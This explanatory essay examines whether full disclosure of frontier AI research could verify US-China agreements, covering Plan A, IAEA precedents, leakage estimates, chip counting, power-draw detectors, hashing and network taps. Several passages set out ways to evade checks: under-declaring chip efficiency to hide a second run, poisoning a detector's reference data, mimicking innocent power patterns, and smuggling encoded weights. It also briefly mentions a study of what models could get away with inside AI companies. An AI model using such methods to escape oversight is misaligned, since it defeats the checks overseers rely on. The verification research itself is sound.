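# Can full disclosure of AI research progress verify international agreements on AI development?

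## What full disclosure proposes and what verification must show

Full disclosure is a proposed foundation for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Each party would have to reveal nearly all its frontier research, meaning research on the most capable AI systems, to the other parties or to the public. Disclosure would cover code, experiments, training runs and results. Most such proposals concern the United States and China, which together host most frontier development and do not trust each other.

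Two rival governments might agree to limit how fast they develop AI, and each would be content with the limit if the other kept to it. But each knows that a secret breakthrough could give the other a lead too large to recover from. Either government may therefore start a hidden programme as insurance, and the agreement then fails even though neither side set out to break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats assurance against secret projects as a key aim of any deal. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, and the think tank IFP has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

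Supporters hope that disclosure would make breaches visible to people with a motive to report them, and that a discovery everyone can read would give its discoverer little advantage. How well disclosure would achieve either effect depends on what a party could still hide.

### What there is to hide

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to run many examples or practice tasks through it and adjust its internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its performance. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference. The model's capability depends on compute (the computing power developers use on it), algorithms (the model's design and training methods) and data. A common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

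Some of these ingredients are much easier to hide than others. Frontier development takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, as Scher and colleagues note, and only a few firms can design or manufacture them. The chips also need buildings and a lot of electricity. Weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. An algorithmic idea may be even easier to hide, since a researcher can memorise it. Large datasets fall somewhere in between.

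This is awkward for a treaty because one ingredient can partly substitute for another. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data, yields more capability from the same compute, so a stock of chips that is too small to worry about today may be a concern in five years. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their proposed cap would grow more capable over time even if the cap did not change.

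### Correctness and completeness

Verification must show two things, which nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2013) describes a right and an obligation to "verify the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". According to an IAEA training course, verifying correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and verifying completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material. In an AI agreement, the disclosed record (everything a party has revealed under the agreement) is correct if it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the agreement covers.

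A record can be accurate without being complete. Suppose a country declares three data centres with 200,000 H100-equivalents and provides a log of every computation run there. Inspectors count the chips and rerun a random sample of 300 logged computations, all of which match the log. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of that size would include at least one false entry about 95 times in 100, so the inspectors can reasonably conclude that the log is mostly or entirely true. Meanwhile, the country trains an unlogged model at a fourth site with 4,000 chips. Sampling more entries would not reveal this site, because the log contains nothing from it.

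Nuclear verification had this gap for about two decades, when the IAEA in practice concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. After it uncovered a hidden weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, its member states made clear that they expected it to look for undeclared activity as well. An article in the IAEA's bulletin concluded that inspectors cannot deal with undeclared activity effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state. This is a problem for an agreement between rivals, because the state that most needs checking is also the least likely to co-operate.

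Nobody can prove that a large country contains no secret laboratory, and the IAEA aims only at "credible assurance". An AI agreement would need something similar. The parties would want good grounds for believing that the record is correct, and that any covert project (AI development that a party or group hides from the agreement) is either too small to matter or likely to come to light in time. Full disclosure helps with correctness because it gives outsiders an enormous record to examine. Its direct contribution to completeness is much smaller, because a party that intends to cheat will publish everything except its covert work.

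### Bohr's open world

The hope that openness could prevent an arms race is older than the field of AI. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, then associated with the American-British atomic project, warned President Roosevelt that preventing a secret competition in atomic weapons would require extraordinary openness about industry and military preparations. He made the warning public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), which called for an "open world" where people everywhere would know about social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, in every country.

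Bohr did not think that publishing science would be enough. His 1945 memorandum, which he reproduced in the letter, pairs universal access to scientific discoveries with international control of every major technical enterprise. He expected this control to be workable because producing the explosive materials took a special kind of effort, which would make supervision easier. In today's AI proposals, chips play the role of those materials.

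Bohr and his successors differ about trust, however. Bohr wanted openness chiefly to create confidence between nations, and wrote that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". He thought that the leading country should make the first offer, and that any state refusing it would in effect confess a lack of faith in its own cause. He put these ideas to American leaders in 1944, 1946 and 1948, but they did not take the initiative he wanted.

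Soviet initiatives came closer to it four decades later. Frank von Hippel, in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), credits the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, with helping to start several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear-weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. The conference, which marked the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter, also discussed the challenges of data and AI.

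### What Plan A asks of the two governments

The most detailed modern proposal is *AI 2040*, usually called by its subtitle, Plan A. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which AI development ends badly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal on 9 July 2026. Plan A is also a scenario, but the project explicitly offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

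Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, outlines the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips, and bring nearly all of them into data centres that the other side may audit. They would then cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together, at the same rate. Unlike Bohr, the planners assume no goodwill, so the arrangement has to be worthwhile even if each government expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

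Full disclosure, which the project calls total research transparency, would have companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments at once while keeping model weights secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained its other principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Conversations with customers would remain private. Each country would keep regulating its own companies while the other could see what they were doing, so there would be no single world regulator. Many companies in many countries would be able to catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built under it would be destroyed, by remote switches controlled by the rival or by other means, so that neither side could race with the extra compute.

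Plan A treats this outcome as unlikely, putting the chance of the plan or something like it happening at between 5 and 20 per cent. By the 80,000 Hours interview in late July 2026, Kokotajlo had come to favour a different first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it.

### Why the plan's authors want openness

The AI Futures Project's first reason for recommending openness is to improve regulation, rather than to help each side catch the other cheating. Governments will have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which training methods to forbid, and at present the only experts with the latest evidence work for the companies that would be regulated. If the research were public, academics, rival firms and foreign scientists could all test a company's argument that its system is safe. The project's second reason is to guard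 against abuse of power. If a company or government tried to train hidden loyalties into a widely used model, it would leave evidence that others could find.

The argument for easier verification, which comes lower down, is fairly narrow. Public logs would attract far more readers than any inspectorate could employ, and a cheat inside a monitored data centre (one that is declared and open to the other side's inspectors and devices) could not predict what analyses all those readers would run. That seems right, but it applies only to prohibited work inside facilities that already appear in the record, so it does not address the fourth site in the earlier example.

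The project does not treat public research as necessary for verification, and it compares total research transparency with three alternatives. The first, filtered transparency, lets inspectors see the research inside a secured site, while outsiders learn about it from reports that both governments have approved. Model weights leave the site for the data centres that serve customers, and researchers can leave too. The project expects researchers to be the main route by which algorithms leak. The second alternative is stricter and seals researchers and inspectors in together to stop such leaks. The third halts compute-intensive research altogether, which would require declarations of compute and physical inspections but no access to anyone's algorithms. The project holds that all four approaches would let the two governments verify their agreement without trusting each other. Under all four,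 each government can see how the other uses its compute.

To check that disclosure is complete, Plan A relies on tracking chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These are the project's own forecasts, and no government has yet attempted such a search. The project acknowledges that openness would also help covert projects, because they could use published algorithms. Its very rough guess is that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, against 47 per cent under filtered transparency. The project accepts the extra leakage because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects. A reader who considers covert projects the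 greater danger has reason to prefer less openness, even on the project's own figures.

### Auditing or restricting the research instead

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, shares the project's enthusiasm for openness but doubts that anyone can bring it about. Cotra is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. With Hjalmar Wijk, she led what Robert Wiblin describes as the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. In contrast to full disclosure, the study required METR's researchers to show in advance why each question bore on the risk of an AI pursuing goals its developers never intended. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the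 blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that total transparency would make it "almost trivial to verify" that companies were following an agreed standard, because outsiders could check directly. This is plausible for known projects at known companies, which is the case Cotra has in mind, but it does not extend to a state that builds a secret project. Cotra also calls total transparency "a very tall order", since the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to hand over enormously valuable intellectual property, and would itself give up much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks a more limited regime, in which third parties audit the companies, is more likely.

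Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict dangerous research instead of publishing it. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Several existing models already exceed the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because better algorithms would make these limits less effective, the draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The team believes the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though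 advances in AI could weaken it. The team sees no political will to adopt it yet.

Participants in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post disagreed over whether to publish AI research or restrict it. One critic feared that open research would eventually produce an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, after which controls on giant data centres would no longer help. The critic proposed limiting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and that either could run it in secret. Kokotajlo objected that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but allowed that the project's own shutdown option "might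 even be better than Plan A".

Much of this dispute depends on how much of algorithmic progress requires large amounts of compute, which the participants could not settle. One of them estimated roughly 90 per cent. If that is about right, a hidden group with few chips could make little use of the disclosed research, and tracking chips would do much to show that disclosure was complete. If small-scale methods can achieve much more than that estimate implies, the fourth site might need only a few dozen chips, and inspectors would have very little to look for.

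## Deciding what must be disclosed, when and to whom

An inspector can report hidden research as a breach only if the agreement required its disclosure. Organisations can legally hide research that falls outside the agreement's definitions, however dangerous it turns out to be. The drafters therefore have to decide which organisations must disclose their research, which records they must hand over, how quickly they must do so, and who may read them.

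### Whose research counts

One approach is to list organisations, for example every company that has trained a model above a certain size. A list would catch the well-known developers, but a government that wanted to evade it could give the work to a university or a new company. Another is to define the subject matter, so that the duty to disclose covers frontier research wherever it takes place. The difficulty is defining what counts as research. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post thought this would be very hard to formalise, particularly if every company was trying to stay just outside the definition. For instance, a company might describe preparing training data as routine engineering, even though better data makes a model more capable.

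Total research transparency largely avoids the problem by basing the duty to disclose on where work is done. The AI Futures Project divides data centres into two types. Research data centres may run experiments and training, which is everything a developer needs to produce new model weights. Inference data centres may run only models on an approved list. Everything that happens in a research data centre is recorded, regardless of what its owner calls it, so inspectors do not have to judge whether a given project is research. They do have to check that the inference data centres run only approved models.

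A disclosure rule based on places misses work that needs little compute, because that work can be done almost anywhere. A researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a handful of chips, and a contractor can build a valuable dataset in an ordinary office. It seems sensible for the rule to cover organisations too, so that any company using a research data centre must also disclose related work it does elsewhere. Work by a group that never uses a declared data centre would still go unrecorded.

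### Which records to require

Within this boundary, the project wants companies to reveal almost everything. Planned Obsolescence gives a version that a drafter could use: roughly, everyone can see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run.

Code and architecture (the design of the model's network) show what a training run was meant to do. A loss curve, which plots a model's errors during training, shows how well the run went, and an unusually steep curve might point to an unreported improvement. Failed experiments also matter because they use compute. Researchers seldom publish them, but without records of them inspectors could not explain what much of a data centre's computing time was used for. Rivals could learn from these records which ideas are not worth the compute, which gives companies a reason to resist disclosing them.

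AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, produce transcripts of their instructions, written reasoning and actions. According to IFP, each recent release of new models has led AI to take over more research tasks from people. An agent's transcript may be the only account of why a company ran one experiment and dropped another. The AI Futures Project would include these transcripts in the disclosures.

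Deciding what to disclose about training data is harder. The project would keep significant fractions of the data inside the data centre, along with some hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how far each update changes the model). Yet a vague description of data can conceal the main advance. Another participant in the launch discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, and complain that nobody could fully reconstruct the work from the paper. By the time American officials raise this with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have probably copied the technique, and no government thinks the missing details are worth a diplomatic fight. An agreement that asked only for a "description" of training data would make this outcome more likely. A better test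 would be whether a competent outsider, working inside the data centre, could reproduce the result.

Keeping data secret while publishing algorithms would also change what companies work on. The participant who doubted that anyone could define research expected companies to favour work that is useful only with proprietary data or hardware. The project partly welcomes this, because it would like regulators to steer companies towards improvements that spread slowly, such as huge libraries of practice environments or methods that work only at large scale. But outside readers often cannot easily assess improvements that rivals cannot easily copy, so a policy that limits leaks could make the disclosed record less informative.

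The project concedes another side effect, which it calls "safety theater". A company that must publish every result may avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its models misbehave. Under a more private arrangement, only auditors and a few other companies would see bad results. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring certain tests.

IFP recommends a much shorter list, with US companies sharing five categories of information: measures of general AI capability and the science behind it, measures of how well AI does AI research, figures on how far each company has automated its own research, risk-management practices and incidents, and the documents that set out how models should behave. The automation figures would include how a company divides its compute among tasks and how far its internal models outperform its released ones. Most of this is summary information,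 and companies would lose less by sharing it than by sharing their code. It would help regulators a good deal, but a rival government could not confirm the figures without seeing the records behind them.

### How soon, and to which readers

The AI Futures Project wants nearly all research to become public immediately. In its scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job after its release. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators see no need for one, and the two countries' leaders eventually agree to prohibit the technique. A critic of the plan cites this episode to complain that the governments have no procedure for settling such disputes beyond bargaining and threats. The ban also comes after everyone who wanted the early results already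 has them, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that continual learning would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

An agreement could instead give inspectors the records at once and the public a copy some months later. The delay would give the two governments time to decide whether to withhold a finding. But until publication, the company that made the finding would have a head start over its commercial rivals, and a small inspectorate would have to spot any problems alone. A delay makes most sense for new training methods and least sense for accounts of how a data centre used its chips, since these could reveal a breach without teaching anyone much about building AI.

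METR's study of frontier companies suggests that a few well-informed inspectors will overlook things that a larger group would notice, though this is one organisation's experience. For months, according to Planned Obsolescence, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss everything the companies had supplied. A single employee carried out one exercise inside a company, and for three weeks had to hide any reaction in meetings with a manager. Once METR could talk to a wider range of peers, many new considerations came up.

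Academics and rival companies, an intermediate audience between inspectors and the public, could read the research in confidence. Rivals would have a good reason to report one another, but they would also share an interest in avoiding rules that bind the whole industry. Governments would choose which experts to admit. In the earlier AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo suggested a compromise that gives the public and scientists different access. The public would know what the latest systems could do and could observe and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the latest models and criticise the safety case, the developer's argument that a system is safe enough.

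IFP generally favours public disclosure, but would reserve some sensitive information for the US government. It also thinks cutting-edge breakthroughs may be less suited to publication, particularly where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. These exceptions make sense in a domestic policy, but in an agreement with China they would withhold the research that China most wants to see.

Restricting the audience also protects less than it might appear to, because American research withheld from the public would still reach China through Chinese inspectors. The AI Futures Project expects people who regularly enter and leave a research site to report most of its algorithms to their governments. A restriction could still slow the spread of new methods to third countries, smaller companies and criminals, and a drafter should justify it on those grounds.

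### How the public would reach the record

Under total research transparency, technology companies would still own and operate the research data centres, but several companies would have buildings on the same campus. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would ensure that each company's computers logged what they did. The logs would feed two databases on the campus. An opaque internal database would hold model weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs), some datasets and some hyperparameters, and no one inside or outside the company could view it directly. A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Only people on the campus could consult it directly.

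Everyone else would use a public database, which would record all the information that enters or leaves the campus. An outsider could request a document, or ask an AI on the campus to search the transparent internal database and write a short report on some line of research. Requesters would bid for the limited outgoing bandwidth in a continuous auction. Whatever the winner received would also go into the public database, where anyone could read it for free. Members of the public could also buy compute on the campus to run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

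In this design, "public" means available on request. The project would limit outgoing information to about 1 megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day, which is ample for code and reports but not for everything the AI agents write. If each agent produces 50 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) a second, the uncompressed transcripts of 5,000 agents would fill the channel, and a frontier company might run many more. Outsiders would therefore depend on AIs inside the campus to read most of the transcripts, and would need some assurance that the logs had not been falsified and that the AIs had searched them properly.

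An auction also favours whoever can pay the most. A company with something to hide could try to outbid its critics, although the public database would show how it had used the bandwidth. Reserving part of the channel for inspectors and for researchers without much money would be an easy precaution.

### What the bandwidth limit protects

The limit exists mainly to keep model weights from leaving. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it at 1 megabyte a second would take a million seconds, or just under 12 days, if the channel carried nothing else. That is a short time for a file that may have cost billions of dollars to produce. But a thief who could use only 1 per cent of the channel without attracting attention would need a little over three years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

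The project gives a single figure and does not specify whether it applies to each campus or to all of them together. If ten campuses held copies of the same model and each had its own allowance, together they could send out the whole file in a little over a day. A treaty should set a total for each model as well as a rate for each site.

The limit would therefore only slow the theft of weights, which also need other protection. In the project's design, no person can view the opaque database, and all outgoing traffic is copied publicly, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else in traffic that many people could inspect. The limit also does not cover a much larger opening, the connection that carries finished weights from the research data centres to the inference data centres, which has to be fast enough for such large files. The inference centres would accept any request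 but release only verified model outputs, and a security failure there would expose the same weights.

### The alternatives and how much would leak

The project's alternatives to total research transparency are filtered transparency, a halt to compute-intensive research, and a regime it calls algorithmic security, which seals researchers and auditors in together. Algorithmic security would also forbid them from sending information out, partly because someone could hide encoded weights in an ordinary-looking report. People outside would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

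| Regime | What leaves the research site, apart from weights sent to inference centres | New training runs? | Can the public examine safety cases? | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except some data and a little other sensitive material | Yes | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, and the researchers themselves | Yes | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
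| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | Yes | No | About 14% |
| Halt to compute-intensive research | No large-scale research to report | No | No new models to examine | No estimate |

The percentages are guesses by people who say they are not security experts and who invite experts to make more detailed forecasts, including of how long the leaks would take. The estimates give no time period, which is a serious gap because a method that leaks after two years may help a rival far less than one that leaks in a week.

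Even with total research transparency, about a third of progress would not leak, because some improvements are hard to pass on. A researcher can memorise a new architecture or explain it in a short paper, but nobody can memorise a huge dataset, and much of the training data would stay inside the campus. The true share that leaks therefore depends on what drives progress, and it would fall if developers came to rely more on data and less on new algorithms.

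These estimates are guesses, but they suggest that confining people reduces leakage more than editing documents does. Moving from total to filtered transparency reduces the estimated leakage by 20 percentage points, and confining the researchers reduces it by another 33. Few leading scientists seem likely to agree to live on a guarded campus for years, so the regime with the lowest estimated leakage may also be the least practical.

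The project prefers openness mainly because it fears poor regulation, but it also thinks algorithms are extremely difficult to protect from a determined state. Its main remedy for leaks is therefore to slow the discovery of new algorithms. The estimates give this position some support. A government that chose filtered transparency would accept weaker public scrutiny and might still lose nearly half of its algorithmic progress.

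### What would stay secret

Every version of full disclosure has exceptions, and a party might use any of them to hide something. The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights, since anyone who obtains them can run the model and train away its safeguards. The participant in the launch discussion who doubted that "research" could be defined pointed out that a rule requiring publication of everything, including weights, would be easier to enforce once agreed, but still leaned against such a rule.

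Customers' conversations would also remain outside the public record. The AI Futures Project's plan would allow "zero data retention" for some uses, meaning that the operator keeps no copy of a customer's questions or the model's answers. The plan's critic reports that it would cap this service at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version of the guarantee, and 100 billion with none. The critic objects that government monitoring devices would make it technically trivial to read most of what people do with AI, at a time when most of the economy runs on it. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

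Privacy makes verification harder, because nobody can check a conversation that no longer exists. Drafters can limit this problem by setting separate disclosure rules for what conversations contain and how much computing they use. An operator could then keep every conversation private and still disclose how many chips served customers, for how long, and with which approved model.

Dangerous findings in biology and computer security are harder to disclose, because the same document may be evidence about a model's safety and a guide to doing harm. The project would require logs when people use AI for research in dangerous fields, and guards would physically carry those logs to the research data centres for safety researchers to study. Computer security offers a partial model for publication. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker first and publish after the maker has had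 time to fix it. A government cannot fix the public's vulnerability to a new pathogen in the same way, so some biological findings might have to stay secret indefinitely. The agreement could require a public notice that such a finding exists and let inspectors from both sides see the details.

### The military exemption

Military and classified research is the exception most likely to undo the agreement. According to The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), the Pentagon wants to train military-specific models on classified intelligence, not just have models answer questions about it. A model trained on secrets may retain some of them in its weights, so neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine such a model, and both would probably ask for an exemption.

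Training a model on intelligence reports takes the same chips, and much the same code and methods, as training any other frontier model. An inspector outside a closed building therefore cannot tell whether developers are adapting an existing model to read satellite photographs or building one more capable than the agreement allows. Each government also decides what to classify, so if the exemption covers all classified work, a government could hide a project by classifying it. Officials could even do so in good faith, because advanced AI has obvious military uses.

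Even a modest exemption could cover a large amount of compute. The imaginary country in the previous section declared 200,000 H100-equivalents and hid 4,000 chips at a fourth site. If the agreement let it exempt a tenth of its declared compute, it could keep 20,000 H100-equivalents out of inspectors' sight without breaking any rule.

A narrower exemption would keep classified content secret but leave the compute open to inspection. The halt regime relies on declarations and physical inspections that do not reveal algorithms, and the parties could apply the same method to military sites. Inspectors would count the chips and confirm that the total stayed under a low ceiling. The agreement could also require military laboratories to start from models trained openly at a research data centre, so that only the final adaptation was secret. Either country's armed forces might refuse to let foreign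 inspectors count their chips. In that case, the parties should treat the exempt sites as unverified and set other limits on the assumption that these sites may be doing work the agreement forbids.

### Publication cannot be undone

Governments can always share research more widely later, but they cannot restrict it again once they have published it. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, one participant said there are plausible arguments both for publishing AI research and for protecting it better against theft. The participant thought this conflict showed how uncertain the right policy is, and saw that as a reason to prefer a plan that governments could amend. The project's scenario likewise assumes that publishing a new kind of algorithm would immediately give it to any covert projects, and that nobody could then take it back.

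Publishing algorithms fits poorly with another of the plan's principles. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that if the deal broke down, the world should more or less return to its state before the deal, which is the reason for destroying the new data centres. But no one could destroy the published algorithms. If the deal collapsed after ten years of open research, the two countries would have roughly their old stock of chips and ten years' worth of better methods. They would resume the race from a more advanced position, and how much more advanced would depend on how far regulation had slowed algorithmic research.

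Another participant warned that newly published techniques might give dangerous capabilities to models whose weights are already public. Thousands of people may hold copies of these models, and no later amendment could recall the copies or the techniques.

Filtered transparency has a milder form of the same defect, because researchers who leave the site take ideas with them. The objection applies most strongly to publishing new training methods immediately, and much less to publishing chip counts, test results or accounts of how a company used its compute. A cautious agreement could require those to be published at once, while new methods were shown only to inspectors until a fixed delay had passed. The parties could shorten the delay as they gained experience. The disadvantage is that governments would have the fewest outside experts able to point out their mistakes in the early years, when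 they would be writing most of the rules.

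## Checking that the disclosed record is true

A company can publish a log of a training run that never happened. If the loss curve falls at a believable rate and the figures agree with one another, a reader who has only the log cannot tell it from a real one. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) warns that records produced only by the trainer can be consistent and still describe "phantom computations". A log becomes good evidence once inspectors can check it against things the company does not control, such as the electricity its chips draw or the signals on its cables.

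*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared work from accounting for everything else that known data centres do. Both matter here. The next section describes the search for undeclared chips at other sites.

Suppose a company declares a training run the size of the one for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. According to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collected, training that model took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 16,384 H100 chips and cost between $60 million and $120 million. Inspectors would want to know whether the chips did only the declared run and whether the published account of it is accurate.

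### Counting chips and measuring power

MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, all of which they could do almost immediately with existing technology. Inspectors could also check the chip count against the building's electricity use. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips in this run would need about 11 megawatts, and another 4,000 chips in the same building would add nearly 3 megawatts.

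Inspectors can also work out whether the declared run would keep the chips busy for the declared time. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model of this size trained on 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical top speed, the run takes 68 days. But a company that reached 40 per cent and declared 30 per cent could report a 90-day run and secretly use the remaining three weeks or so to train a second model with a third as much compute.

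Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem. Full disclosure would help, because anyone with some chips of the same kind could run the published code and roughly measure its speed. However, speed on a few chips imperfectly predicts speed on 16,000.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or soon. Power use also gives some evidence of this division. In a pilot from November 2026, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden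 among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is a good result for a simple external device, but it comes from one chip running a very small model, and nobody had tuned the evasion to defeat the detector. At the same false alarm rate, 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The method also relies on honest reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

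For a 2026 online assessment of Plan A's compute verification, a self-described non-expert had an AI model schedule a small training run so that the chip's power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. The likeness was decent but imperfect. An operator with that much control might also be able to imitate the power pattern of an innocent workload.

### Fixing the code and data in advance

Power readings reveal almost nothing about which data a model was trained on. To make that checkable, the company has to commit to its training data before the run starts, which it can do by publishing hashes of the data files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

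In the scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the company publishes hashes of the model's architecture, its training data and its starting weights. During training, the chips also hash some of the intermediate results in every layer at every step. After an auditor signs the finished sequence of hashes, a random draw selects the steps that the company must account for. The draw comes last because a company that knew the selected steps in advance could carry them out honestly and invent the rest.

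Under total research transparency the code would be public, so its hash would only record which version ran. Hashes are more useful for the weights and the withheld data. The company can arrange them in a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many items into one, and later prove that a particular batch belonged to the declared dataset without revealing the other batches. Inspectors inside the data centre could then read a random sample of documents and compare them with the public description.

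Matching the hashes and rerunning the training steps would prove which data the company used, but not where the data came from. If a more capable secret model had written part of the dataset, the declared model would inherit some of the secret model's ability, and an inspector who checked only the training run would find nothing wrong.

The company also has to keep the data it hashed. One copy of this model's weights is 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps fill 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster. Saving every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes, so the company would save occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them on request.

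### Recording the network

The hashes described so far all come from the company's own machines. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, would give inspectors a separate record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that taps hash the messages machines exchange during training. If the software is fully reproducible, the declared code, data and weights determine those messages exactly, so a company that fabricated a run would also have to generate matching traffic at the right time. The taps would miss messages between chips inside the same machine.

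Naci Cankaya, who works on verification at MIRI, estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, and taps on the much faster links inside between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment. Checking a training run would probably require the more expensive internal taps, and engineers still have to establish whether the optical splitters will work reliably at the speeds involved.

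Neither government would trust a tap that the other had built. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore design a gateway in which simple glass splitters give the company a copy of everything the inspectors' device sends out. The device should send only hashes, which the company can recalculate to check. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in each data packet, where the company might hide messages, with random numbers that both sides help generate. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A gateway at the edge of a data centre would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out, but would not stop the work itself.

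Full disclosure would not remove the need for hashing, because the traffic inside a research data centre includes weights and withheld data.

In an inference data centre, where training is forbidden, inspectors can restrict the network as well as record it. Plan A would remove the fast links between racks that training normally uses. The online assessment notes that the ordinary network may be only about four times slower than those links, so it would need its own limit. At 10 megabytes a second per rack, which might be enough for inference, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day. Training methods that exchange compressed updates infrequently might be only about ten times slower, by the author's rough calculation, but nobody knows how well they would work with thousands of racks.

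Those methods require each rack to build up changes in its own memory, so regular memory wipes would make them much harder to use. The engineering firm Amodo Design has been testing a way to prove that a wipe has happened, which it describes in *Memory Wipes*. The machine fills its memory with data calculated from a number that the inspectors supply. It must then return randomly chosen pieces of that data too quickly to have recalculated them, which shows that the data is in memory and has left no room for anything else.

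The online assessment presents a projection as a measurement when it reports that wiping a rack took about 24 hours. Amodo Design filled a single one-terabyte drive in about 95 minutes and scaled the result up to a system with 15 terabytes. Amodo's corrected estimate for a wipe without the disks is 43 minutes. A contributor to Plan A replied to the assessment that the disks could sit outside the racks. This would also remove the more than 100 terabytes of disk space per rack that the assessment's author thought would survive a wipe. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would still take up 3 per cent of a machine's working time.

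### Running the computations again

Inspectors use recomputation to check these records against each other. They pick a logged step at random, load the weights and data that the company committed to, run the declared code, and compare the result with the hashes and the network recording.

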